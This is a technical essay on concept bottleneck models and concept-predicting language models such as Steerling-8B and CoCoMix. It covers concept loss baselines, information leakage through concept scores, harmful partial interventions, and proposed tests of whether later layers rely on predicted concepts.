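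More recent work on image models finds that concept accuracy is a poor guide to concept quality even where no bypass exists. Debole and colleagues evaluated concept bottleneck models that learned their concepts from the outputs of vision-language models (networks trained on images and text together). Across three datasets, accuracy and quality were not strongly correlated. Quality here means, among other things, that a concept variable doesn't carry information about other concepts or the label.

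### What a concept loss of 0.002 measures

For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002, where lower is better. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post by the company that built the model, presents concept loss as the measure of whether the model detects the right concepts. Even a loss this close to zero needs a baseline to show whether the predictions are accurate.

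The loss works on chunks, which are short spans of text of around 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Each chunk $x$ has a label $y_c$ for every concept $c$, equal to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The model gives each concept a probability $k_c$, and the loss for the chunk is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\big[\,y_c \ln k_c + (1-y_c)\ln(1-k_c)\,\big], \qquad n = 33{,}732 .$$

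Each chunk contains only a handful of the 33,732 concepts, so nearly all the terms are for absent concepts. A model makes those terms tiny by giving every concept a very low probability.

Consider a predictor that never looks at the text and gives every concept the same probability $p$, the average rate at which concepts occur. Its loss is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

With 10 concepts per chunk, $p$ is $10/33{,}732$, or about 0.0003, and the constant guess has a loss of 0.0027. The true number of concepts per chunk seems to be a little lower. To check their labels, Madsen and colleagues scored 4.93 million pairs of a chunk and a concept assigned to it, drawn from about 597,000 chunks. If they scored every assigned concept, the average is 8.3 per chunk, and the constant guess has a loss of 0.0023. Rounded to three decimals, this is 0.002, the same as Steerling-8B's loss.

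The estimate of 8.3 concepts per chunk is rough, because those chunks came from a sample enriched for rare concepts and the model's validation text may differ. But the constant guess rounds to 0.002 for any average between about 5 and 9.

The baseline is also weaker than it needs to be. A predictor that ignores the text could still give each concept a probability equal to its frequency, so that "neutral tone" gets a higher probability than an obscure theorem. The third row of the table assumes, for illustration, that a tenth of the concepts account for 90% of the labels. The fourth row describes a competent detector that narrows each chunk to 16 or 17 candidate concepts and gives each a probability of 0.5. Half of these candidates are correct, and the detector misses no concept that is present.

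| Predictor | Depends on the text? | Concept loss |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for all concepts, 10 per chunk | No | 0.0027 |
| Same probability for all concepts, 8.3 per chunk | No | 0.0023 |
| Each concept's own frequency, 8.3 per chunk | No | 0.0019 |
| Half of the candidates correct, none missed | Yes | 0.0003 |
| Steerling-8B, as reported | Yes | 0.002 |

The reported loss, 0.002, is much closer to the losses of the predictors that ignore the text than to that of the competent detector. That doesn't prove that Steerling-8B detects concepts badly. Training hides some of the tokens and scores the concepts predicted at the hidden positions, so some labels are impossible to guess. Cross-entropy, the type of loss used here, also penalizes badly scaled probabilities. A head that ranked the right concepts first but gave them far too little probability would have a high loss and could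 still be useful, so a loss of 0.002 doesn't distinguish a useful head from a useless one.

Small differences matter on this scale. Madsen and colleagues count their forecast of Steerling-8B's concept loss as a success because it came within 0.0004 of the measured value, but that is about a sixth of the distance from the constant guess to a perfect score. They also describe a rise in concept loss during pretraining as small in absolute terms, but any rise on this scale would be. The curve that Guide Labs fitted to smaller models gives a loss of 0.0023 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the same as the estimate for the constant guess. The better evidence that the heads respond to the text is that the loss keeps falling as models get larger. Even a small model should learn early on how common each concept is, so learning those frequencies should not explain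 the continued fall.

Counting correct yes-or-no answers would be no better, because a predictor that always answers "absent" is right 99.98% of the time at 8.3 concepts per chunk. For this reason, Debole and colleagues reject accuracy for rare concepts and use the area under the ROC curve. For one concept, this is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen example without it. A constant guess gets 0.5, however rare the concept is. The average of this area over Steerling-8B's concepts would be a much better measure than the loss of whether the head can detect them.

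Even a perfect concept loss would leave a gap between the chunk and the word. The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not where, so the model combines its token-level predictions $k_{c,t}$ into

$$k_c = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t}).$$

One confident token is enough to make the concept prediction for a whole chunk correct. If "legal language" has the value 0.95 at "judge" and 0 everywhere else in a legal chunk, the chunk's prediction is 0.95. But the concept contributes nothing when the model outputs "defendant", because its value at that position is 0.

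### Labels from a machine annotator

Steerling-8B learned its concepts from text labelled by other models. Madsen and colleagues had a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model write free-form tags for 44 million chunks of text. They grouped the tags into clusters, which the Mistral model then named. They trained a much smaller classifier on 2.3 million chunks to assign the resulting concepts, and used it to label the whole corpus of about 11 billion chunks. The concept loss therefore measures how well Steerling-8B reproduces the small classifier's labels.

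To check the classifier, the researchers asked the Mistral model to rate each assigned concept from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), with 2 meaning a tangential connection or surface mention and 3 meaning moderately present. The average rating was 2.94. They counted a 2 as a success, and 95.5% of chunks averaged at least 2. The same model wrote the tags, which might make it lenient, although human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on small samples from the earlier stages of the pipeline.

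This check covers only the concepts that the classifier assigned, so it can't reveal any that the classifier missed. Madsen and colleagues treat a missing label as unknown when they train the classifier, but Steerling-8B's concept loss counts it as a zero. The loss therefore goes up when the model correctly recognises a concept that the classifier missed.

People did test the names. Nine annotators reviewed 100 concepts, typically with three people per concept. For each concept, they saw the words that occur unusually often in text with that concept, but not its name. In 55% of their responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a second round, covering 34 of the concepts, eight annotators rated how well candidate names fitted the words, without knowing where each name came from. The machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged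 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is decent evidence that the machine names its clusters sensibly, but it doesn't show that the classifier puts the names on the right chunks, and the tests didn't involve Steerling-8B.

### Names and favoured tokens

A second score, known concept alignment, comes closer to the output. Each named concept $c$ has a learned vector $K_c$, and the concept adds

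$$k_c\, K_c^\top W_y$$

to the logit of token $y$. Madsen and colleagues list the tokens with the highest $K_c^\top W_y$, which are the ones the concept would raise most, and the Mistral model rates how well they match the concept's name and description. For a concept about academic publishers, tokens such as "Wiley" and "ISBN" would count as matches. Over a random sample of concepts, the average was 3.77 out of 5 after the second stage of training. A rating of 4 means that most tokens fit, with some noise, and 3 means that a significant number are off topic.

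Unlike concept loss, this score measures the path from the concept to the words. It shows that if a typical named concept were active, it would mostly push the model towards words that suit its name. But the score leaves out $k_c$, so it doesn't show whether the concept is ever active. It also ignores the length of $K_c$, because shortening a vector doesn't change which tokens rank first.

That makes it possible to repeat the zero-weight construction inside Steerling-8B's own design. Take the finished model and multiply the vector of every named concept by 0.001. The sum of the named concepts, $\hat k$, shrinks to a thousandth of its size, and the residual term makes up the difference:

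$$\bar h = 0.001\,\hat k + \hat u + (\varepsilon + 0.999\,\hat k) = h .$$

The altered model gives every token the same probability as the original, although its named concepts contribute only a thousandth as much to the logits. The concept loss is unchanged because a separate set of weights computes $k_c$ from $h$, and the alignment score is unchanged because every concept still favours the same tokens in the same order. Concept contribution, a third measure that Madsen and colleagues report, would change because it compares the sizes of the terms in each logit.

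The alignment score also needs some care as evidence that training on concepts produces meaningful vectors without direct supervision. Madsen and colleagues say that no training objective directly supervises the score, which is true of pretraining. But in the second stage, they insert concept vectors into the hidden state and train the model to respond with words typical of each concept. They added this objective because a highly active concept might still favour unrelated words, such as fillers. The objective seems to account for little of the score, however, which was already 3.73 before that stage.

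### What accuracy does establish

Accurate concept predictions show that the hidden state contains information about the labels, and a loss can put a number on it. Let $H(c)$ be the lowest loss that a predictor can reach for concept $c$ without looking at the text, and $L_c$ the model's average loss on that concept. The information that $h$ carries about the label is then at least

$$I(h; c) \ge H(c) - L_c .$$

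For a concept present in half of all passages, $H(c)$ is 0.69 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If the model's loss is 0.10, the hidden state carries at least 0.59 of the possible 0.69 nats of information about the concept. Applying this to Steerling-8B would require each concept's frequency and a loss reported to more decimal places. The published figures give a baseline of at most about 0.0023 and a loss between 0.0015 and 0.0025, which is too imprecise to show whether the average bound is above zero.

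An accurate head can also be useful without affecting the output. It can sort or search documents by topic and flag passages for a person to check, provided someone has tested it on similar text. For explanations, accuracy mainly helps rule out wrong ones. If a variable called "legal language" is no better than chance at detecting legal passages, an explanation that cites it by name is wrong, however strongly the variable affects the output. If it detects them well, the explanation might be right, and the next step is to change the variable and see whether the output changes.

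## Can a concept that is used carry more than its name says?

Suppose a researcher lowers "legal language" and the output changes by the predicted amount. The variable is then part of the computation, but it may still leak, meaning it carries information beyond what its name describes and the output uses that information. Leaked information goes through the concept channel, unlike information in a bypass. Swapping the whole channel in a leaky closed bottleneck would therefore make the output match the source's, and the test wouldn't detect the leak.

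### Two facts in one number

Take a closed bottleneck with a single concept, "legal language", that has to choose between the words "prosecutor" for criminal cases and "plaintiff" for civil ones. Annotators labelled 72.5% of the passages as legal language, in the same proportion for both kinds of case, and the network can't tell which ones they chose. The best concept prediction is therefore 0.725 for every passage. Suppose the network instead predicts 0.71 for criminal cases and 0.74 for civil ones, and the last layer scores "plaintiff" against "prosecutor" as

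$$s = 100\,(\hat c - 0.725).$$

The score is $-1.5$ for criminal cases and $+1.5$ for civil ones, which gives "plaintiff" a probability of 18% or 82%. (The numbers are invented.)

A model passes on a soft concept as a graded value, such as 0.71, and a hard concept as only 0 or 1. Rounding turns both 0.71 and 0.74 into 1, so the last layer would receive the same input for both kinds of case and could not distinguish them.

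Predicting 0.71 and 0.74 instead of 0.725 raises the concept loss by only about 0.0006 on average, while the loss on the choice of word falls from 0.69 to 0.20. If training minimises the word loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss, leaking lowers the total unless $\lambda$ is above about 870. In the image experiments below, $\lambda$ is usually 1 or less.

The code also makes a correct edit harmful. If a user sees that a criminal passage is clearly legal language and sets the value to 1, the score jumps to 27.5 and the model chooses "plaintiff" with near certainty.

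### Joint, sequential and independent training

Whether the output comes to depend on such a code is partly a matter of how the two parts of the model learn. Let $L_c$ be the concept loss and $L_y$ the label loss. The three regimes that Koh and colleagues compared minimise the following losses, summed over the training examples:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{independent:}\quad & L_c(g(x), c) \text{ for } g, \quad L_y(f(c), y) \text{ for } f\\
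\text{sequential:}\quad & L_c(g(x), c) \text{ for } g, \text{ then } L_y(f(g(x)), y) \text{ for } f\\
\text{joint:}\quad & L_y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_c(g(x), c) \text{ for both}
\end{aligned}$$

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how joint training could lead a classifier of cats and dogs to encode the animal in its concept scores. Both animals have fur and a tail, but the network can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can learn to compare the two scores.

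*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* tested this on the knee x-rays by reducing the ten clinical findings to one. Depending on the finding, a jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50 on the arthritis grade, while a predictor given the annotated value of the same finding had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. With all ten findings, the joint model's error was 0.42, so a single variable named after one finding already contained most of what the network could extract about the grade.

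The paper describes the independent and sequential models as performing about as well as the true finding, but its figures are less reassuring about sequential training. The sequential model had a lower error than the true finding in nine of ten cases, by as much as 0.09, while the independent model had a lower error in six, by at most 0.05. Some of this improvement may be harmless, since a graded estimate can express how doubtful a finding is.

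### Leakage that nobody trained for

In sequential training, the label loss never reaches $g$, so it can't train $g$ to encode extra information in the concept scores. But $f$ can learn to use any extra information the scores already contain. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed this with a model that predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only its scores for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were always false, and kept odd and even digits equally common. The true concept values would give an accuracy of 50%, but the sequential model reached 69%.

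Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, repeated the experiment without 3s and 4s. They got 67.3% from soft concepts and 50.5% from hard ones. They also explain the effect with points on a plane, which form four clusters at heights of $-2$, $-1$, $1$ and $2$. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper half, and the label alternates with height:

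| Height | True concept | Label | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| $-1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| $1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| $2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Here the soft score is the sigmoid of the height, which lies between 0 and 1. Knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label, because each half contains both labels equally often. But a classifier has to measure height to predict the concept, and its score shows how far a point is from the boundary, so the four soft scores identify the four clusters. In the experiment, soft concepts predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy and hard ones with 49.5%.

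Mahinpei and colleagues also found this in the digit images, where the score for "is a 4" has a correlation of $-0.72$ with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most. That position alone predicts whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

### What hard concepts prevent, and what they lose

Passing on only a hard value, 0 or 1, removes the information in the size of a concept's score, but a set of hard values can still carry more than the concepts' names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of digit images and defined each "concept" as lying on one side of a plane. These concepts mean nothing to a person. One of them predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 55.8% accuracy in hard form and 59.2% in soft form, which keeps the score. With 100 of them, accuracy rose to 78.3% and 92.4%. Together, the hard values gave useful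 information about where each image lay in the space, and the soft values gave more.

Hard concepts also discard information that a concept's name does cover. A value of 0.5 for "legal language" can mean that the passage is borderline, and a good label predictor may need that information. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concepts were impossible to determine for every point with one of the two labels. Soft concepts gave 99.7% accuracy, and thresholding them reduced it to 51.9%. The gap between soft and hard performance is therefore an unreliable measure of leakage, because part of it can come from discarding legitimate uncertainty.

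Havasi and colleagues compared the regimes on the bird photographs. In their measure of concept accuracy, an image counts as correct only if the model gets all 112 attributes right.

| Training | Values passed on | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Soft | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Sequential | Soft | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 1$ | Soft | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Soft | 47.9% | 82.7% |
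| Joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Soft | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Independent | Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |

The model with $\lambda = 0.01$ gets all 112 attributes right in only 0.1% of the images, yet it names the species correctly in 82.1%. Such a low rate is possible even if the model predicts individual attributes well, because a model that got each attribute right 94% of the time, with independent errors, would also get all 112 right in only 0.1% of the images. The comparison between hard and soft models is also confounded, because the hard model had a larger label predictor and trained for longer.

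Correcting the concepts gives stronger evidence. When the researchers replaced predicted attributes with the true ones, the independent and hard models became more accurate, but the sequential and joint models soon became less accurate. Even with every attribute corrected, these last two models still misidentified species. The true attributes in this dataset are enough to determine the species, so their label predictors must have relied on something in the predicted scores that the corrections removed.

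### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure is the surplus accuracy over the best predictor from true concepts. If $A(\cdot)$ is the accuracy with which a set of values predicts the label, the surplus is

$$S = A(\hat c) - A(c).$$

In a synthetic task from Mahinpei and colleagues, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. A network predicted those concepts with 87.0% accuracy, and its outputs predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy, 21.4 points higher than the true concepts did. The gap was only 15.0 points with a sigmoid on the output layer, so it partly reflects a design choice unrelated to the concepts.

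A positive surplus is good evidence of leakage, but a model can also leak when the surplus is zero or negative, because errors in the concept predictions can hide the leakage. The joint x-ray model with all ten findings had an error of 0.42, while the true findings gave 0.16. By this measure it doesn't leak, even though its one-finding versions leaked heavily.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by asking what the predicted concepts add for someone who already has the true ones:

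$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

$H(y \mid c)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. In the court example, the true concept leaves "prosecutor" and "plaintiff" equally likely, which is 0.69 nats of uncertainty. The predicted values 0.71 and 0.74 identify the right word, so the leakage is 0.69 nats. In practice, the researchers estimate leakage by training one classifier on $c$ and another on $\hat c$ and $c$ together, then subtracting the second classifier's loss from the first's.

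The estimate depends on how good those classifiers are. Estimates were sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and random forests often produced such values. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable. The main tests used synthetic data with 5 classes, 50 or 200 concepts and at most 10,000 examples. Their "predicted" concepts were constructed with a known amount of leakage. In a preliminary test on jointly trained models, the measured leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, as expected.

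This score also misses, by design, any information that one concept's variable carries about another concept on the list. If the variable for "legal language" also carries information about "formal tone", and "formal tone" is on the list, the true list already contains that information and the score stays at zero. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore reports two scores. The first compares how much information a predicted concept and its true value each give about the label. The second compares how much information the concepts in a pair give about each other when they are predicted and when they are true. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523 on the first and 0.0124 on the second. The lowest of the four architectures scored 0.0017 and 0.0000, but it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a model can have near-perfect leakage scores without using its concepts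 at all.

A third approach looks at concepts that shouldn't help, as in the digit experiment. Debole and colleagues extend it to a whole bottleneck. They sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest, and compare the label accuracy of learned and true concepts along this ordering:

$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\mathrm{gap}_\ell, 0).$$

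Each gap is positive when the learned concepts predict the label better than the true ones, and $Z$ scales the result so that a value near 1 means heavy leakage. The measure works best for irrelevant concepts, because their true values don't help predict the label, so predicting them badly loses no predictive power. For relevant concepts, prediction errors can hide the gain from leakage, and the formula then counts the gap as zero.

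The two information-based approaches also share a limit with probes, because they measure information in the concept values that the model may not use to produce its output. Surplus accuracy avoids this limit if researchers compute it with the model's own label predictor.

### The case for letting concepts leak

Mahinpei and colleagues also showed why a short list of concepts makes leakage likely. They generated data from three independent yes-or-no facts, with a label that is positive when at least two of them are true. Then they trained a joint model with only two of the facts as concepts. When those two differ, the label depends on the third, so the two facts alone allow at most 75% accuracy. The model exceeded 90% whenever $\lambda$ was 0.1 or less. Each of its two concept variables still tracked its own fact almost perfectly, but also carried information about the missing third. Adding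 an unlabelled variable didn't reliably move that information out of the concept variables.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the missing third fact is the normal situation. Real lists of concepts rarely contain everything that determines the label, and a model that uses nothing else must be inaccurate. He proposes that leakage is benign under two conditions. Let $r$ be the part of the representation that edits to the concepts leave alone, and let $-i$ mean all concepts except number $i$:

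$$I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c), \qquad I(y; \hat c_i \mid r, \hat c_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i}).$$

The first condition, sufficiency, requires $r$ to hold all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the true concepts. The second, localisation, requires each concept variable to contribute as much information about the label as the true concept would. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that measures label errors when every concept is set to its true value.

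He tested this on the birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A model with 500 unlabelled units beside the 22 attributes identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independent model without such units identified 47.6%. The two predicted the attributes about equally well. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' last layers, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Without the added loss, the average was 2.0.

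The overlap is weak evidence that the two models reason alike. Five attributes with weights of 1 can top the ranking while 500 other units with weights of 0.1 together contribute ten times as much to the score. The large gain in accuracy suggests that the unlabelled units matter a great deal. Espinosa Zarlenga also counts information in such units as leakage, whereas here they count as a bypass. His main experiment therefore supports models with a bypass better than it supports a "legal language" variable that also encodes the kind of case.

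He also objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without giving a criterion that could prove them wrong. That is a fair complaint about much of the literature, but semantic faithfulness is such a criterion. If the variable called "legal language" also distinguishes criminal from civil cases, and the output depends on that distinction, its name describes it incompletely. He argues more convincingly that a partial explanation can still be useful if readers know it is partial.

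### Corrections that make the output worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), by Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues including Espinosa Zarlenga, replies to Espinosa Zarlenga's own proposal. It proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large damage even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

A simpler example than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose the label equals a single concept, $y = c$, and the model sometimes gets the concept wrong, at the same rate whether it is present or absent. Suppose also that $r$ is 1 exactly when the concept prediction is wrong, and that the last layer reverses $\hat c$ whenever $r = 1$. The output is then always right. Sufficiency holds because the true concept determines the label, and localisation holds because $\hat c$ determines the label once $r$ is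 known. But if a user corrects a wrong concept prediction, $r$ is still 1, so the last layer reverses the corrected value and the output becomes wrong.

On the bird data, Verghese and colleagues trained models with unlabelled units on 80 different sets of 50 attributes, then corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 attributes slightly reduced the average label loss instead of raising it as before. But along 91.2% of the orders, the partly corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one at some point. A further loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the output worse, reduced this to 51.4%.

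These percentages overstate the practical damage. An order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by any amount at any of its steps, and the largest rise averaged only 0.0054 with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss. But an average over many images can be small even when the harm to a few is large. People also usually correct only a few concepts, so a model that becomes reliable only after 50 corrections isn't much use for oversight.

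The dispute is about which models are useful. Neither side claims that the named concepts account for the whole output. A model with benign leakage may be accurate and easy to correct even though much of its output depends on information that its concept names leave out.

### Language models

These experiments used images, hospital records and synthetic data, but the mechanism in the table of heights applies to any classifier whose scores reflect distance from a boundary. Language models also have far more concepts, which makes the capacity for leakage much larger. Suppose each concept prediction is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Undoing the sigmoid gives

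$$\ln\frac{\hat c_i}{1 - \hat c_i} = w_i^\top h .$$

Undoing the sigmoid on a concept's value gives one linear equation about the hidden state $h$. If $h$ has 4,096 entries, then 4,096 concepts with linearly independent weights determine it completely. Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts. In principle, even a closed bottleneck with that many soft concepts could pass on the entire hidden state, so the output could use information that the concept names don't describe. Real models would lose some of this information to rounding and to values very close to 0 or 1, and a linear last layer can't undo the sigmoid exactly. Keeping only a few of the largest concept values would further reduce how much information gets through.

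Joint training encourages a language model to use this capacity. The token loss rewards any information that helps to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and no list of concepts contains all of it. The loss may push less of this information into the named concepts if a bypass or a set of discovered concepts already carries it, although Mahinpei and colleagues show that named concepts can still carry extra information when the model has an extra variable to hold it. Discovered concepts raise the problem only once someone names them, because an unnamed variable makes no claim about its content.

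The existing measures are hard to apply to Steerling-8B because each needs true concept values to compare with, and the model's labels come from a machine annotator and apply to whole chunks of text. Suppose the model's value for "legal language" rises at the word "judge" and falls two words later. This change can't be predicted from the chunk's label, so the information-theoretic score would count any help the change gives in predicting the next token as leakage, even though the model may be locating the concept more precisely than the label does. The test on irrelevant concepts is hard to apply for a different reason, which is that hardly any concept is irrelevant to every token in a vocabulary.

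The scores that Madsen and colleagues report for Steerling-8B don't detect leakage either. Concept loss would hardly change if the model encoded extra information in small differences in a concept's value, such as 0.71 versus 0.74. Known concept alignment and concept contribution don't measure what makes a concept active.

Swapping concept values between passages with the same concept labels could detect leakage. Suppose annotators labelled a criminal passage and a civil passage identically, and we give the first the concept values of the second while leaving everything else fixed. If "prosecutor" becomes less likely and "plaintiff" more likely, the values carried information about the kind of case, and the output used it. Repeating this over many pairs, with control pairs in which both passages concern the same kind of case, would separate the effect from ordinary variation in how strongly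 a passage expresses its concepts. The test needs token probabilities and matched passages, but not a true concept value for every token.

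## Do models that mix predicted concepts into their hidden states rely on them?

CoCoMix, ConceptLM and NCP-ArchPreview each predict concepts partway through the network and pass them to the later layers together with the hidden states. There is good evidence that models built this way learn faster, but almost all of it comes from comparing separately trained models. None of the three papers reports the effect of removing or swapping the predicted concepts in a trained model, so we don't know how much of the output depends on them.

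### How CoCoMix makes its concept vector

CoCoMix takes its concepts from another language model. Tack and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had already fitted to it. The autoencoder rewrites the hidden state from GPT-2's sixth layer (of 12) as 32 active features out of 32,768, and these features are the concepts. During training, the following happens at every token position $t$:

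1. GPT-2 processes the same text as the new model, and the autoencoder turns its hidden state into features.
2. An attribution score estimates how much each feature affects GPT-2's prediction of the next token. The four features with the highest scores become the labels.
3. In the new model, a linear layer called the prediction head reads the hidden state $h_t$ and gives each of the 32,768 concepts a score. The concept loss rewards high scores for the four labels.
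4. The model sets all but the largest scores to zero and compresses the rest into one vector, as long as $h_t$.
5. It inserts that vector beside $h_t$, and the remaining layers process the longer sequence.

In symbols, with $M$ for the prediction head, $W$ for a matrix with one column per concept and $b$ for a constant vector:

$$z_t = M h_t, \qquad \hat c_t = W\,\mathrm{TopK}(z_t) + b .$$

The finished model no longer needs GPT-2 or the autoencoder, because it predicts the concepts itself.

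Inserting the concept vector $\hat c_t$ doesn't change $h_t$. The two larger models insert the vector after layer 6 of 24, so the remaining 18 layers could compute the next token from the hidden states, as an ordinary model does. The vector also adds no information about the passage, because the model computes it from $h_t$.

The insertion adds computation, since the head has already processed the hidden state and the later layers have twice as many positions to work with. The labels do bring in outside knowledge about which features mattered to GPT-2, but this knowledge enters through the weights during training. The concept loss trains the layers that produce $h_t$ as well as the head, so a model can benefit from the labels through its hidden states alone.

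### Labels chosen with the next token in view

The attribution score of feature $i$ is its strength $c_i$ multiplied by a gradient:

$$a_i = c_i \cdot \frac{\partial}{\partial c_i}\big[-\ln p(x_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $p(x_{t+1})$ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the token that actually comes next. The product estimates how much the feature changes GPT-2's loss on that token. (With the sign as printed, an active feature gets a high score for making the true token less likely. Tack and colleagues say they want the concepts that matter most for predicting that token, so the sign is probably a slip, and the example below reverses it.)

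With either sign, the label depends on a token that comes after the passage. For example, suppose that on "The judge sentenced the", GPT-2 has a feature for people on trial with a strength of 1.5 and one for companies with a strength of 0.5 (both numbers are invented).

| True next token | Score for "people on trial" | Score for "companies" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "defendant" | $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ | $0.5 \times (-0.4) = -0.2$ | "people on trial" |
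| "company" | $1.5 \times (-0.2) = -0.3$ | $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ | "companies" |

The passage is the same in both rows, but the label changes with the next word. CoCoMix has to predict the label from the passage alone, so the best it can do is average over the words $y$ that might follow:

$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{passage}) = \sum_y p(y \mid \text{passage})\; p(\text{label} \mid \text{passage}, y).$$

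If a model gives "defendant" a probability of 80% and "company" 20%, it should give "people on trial" 80%. It could reach this answer by guessing the next word and then working out what the likely words are about. The concept would then come from the guess at the word, though someone who saw a high score for "people on trial" just before "defendant" would naturally think the concept led to the word. The head reads a fairly early layer, where guesses about the next word are probably still rough, so deriving concepts from those guesses may explain only part of the head's accuracy.

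Tack and colleagues also tried choosing the labels by how active each feature was, which doesn't involve the next token. Training was 17.5% more sample-efficient when they chose labels by attribution instead. We would expect this gain if the labels work partly as extra hints about the next token, but attribution may also help by filtering out irrelevant features.

### What the CoCoMix training runs show

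For their headline result, Tack and colleagues trained a CoCoMix model with 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. It needed 43 billion fewer tokens (21.5%) than an ordinary model to reach the same perplexity. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) But by a rough count from the layer sizes, CoCoMix uses about 1.6 times as much computation per token, because 18 of its layers process two vectors for every token. It therefore used more computation in total to reach that perplexity.

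To separate the parts of the method, the researchers trained models with 69 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. One comparison used pause tokens, which are extra learned vectors that give a model more positions to compute with but say nothing about the passage. They present the results as curves, which come to this:

| Concept loss | Vector inserted beside each hidden state | Result |
|---|---|---|
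| No | None | The ordinary model |
| Yes | None | Modestly lower perplexity |
| No | Output of the same head, without concept labels | Little effect |
| No | Pause token | Worse than CoCoMix |
| Yes | Predicted concepts (CoCoMix) | Best result |
| Yes | Pause token | Not reported |

A model trained with the concept loss but without insertion predicts concepts without feeding them into its later layers, so its gain must come from better hidden states. CoCoMix, which does insert them, gains more, and this extra gain is the best sign in the paper that the later layers use the concept vector.

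Other explanations are possible, however. Once the concept loss has improved the hidden states, extra positions may help more, whatever they contain. Inserting the concept vector also lets the token loss train the prediction head, which could improve the hidden states further. Training a model with both the concept loss and pause tokens would test the first explanation. If that model did as well as CoCoMix, the content of the concept vector would have added nothing. Tack and colleagues conclude from their pause-token comparison that the inserted vector contains useful information. But their pause-token models, one of which learned to copy GPT-2's token probabilities, lacked both the concept vector and the concept loss, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

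Performance dropped in another variant, where the head predicted GPT-2's whole hidden state instead of selected concepts, so the choice of training target matters. A variant that added the concept vector to $h_t$ instead of inserting it separately did better than an ordinary model but worse than the model with insertion. Both are again comparisons between models trained under different conditions.

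In a trained CoCoMix model with 386 million parameters, 5.8% of the columns of $W$, or about 1,900 concepts, had a length below 0.01. Predicting one of these concepts hardly changes the inserted vector, so even a correct prediction can have almost no effect on the output. Tack and colleagues infer that the model learned to ignore concepts that weren't useful.

Another possibility is that the model rarely predicted them. The optimizer shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and a column that gets no other updates keeps shrinking. At the published settings, this alone would shrink an unused column to about 1/500 of its original size over the 200-billion-token runs, but only to about half over the 20-billion-token runs.

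The other 94% of the columns aren't near zero, so the inserted vector does vary with the concepts, but the later layers might still rely mostly on the hidden states. A column's effect also depends on the size of the score that multiplies it, not just on the column's length.

### Tests that a finished CoCoMix model still needs

When the largest models were trained on 20 billion tokens, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 14.3 on web text and CoCoMix had 13.9, a difference of about 0.03 nats of loss per token. If someone then replaced every $\hat c_t$ in the trained CoCoMix model with the average concept vector, the loss might rise by 0.001 nats because the later layers hardly use the vector, or by a whole nat because they have come to depend on it for things that an ordinary model does in some other way. Either outcome is compatible with all the training results above.

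The replacement should leave the extra positions in place. Deleting them would also remove the computation they allow, so the loss could rise even if the predicted concepts were irrelevant. An interchange test could then show whether the output follows the content of the vectors.

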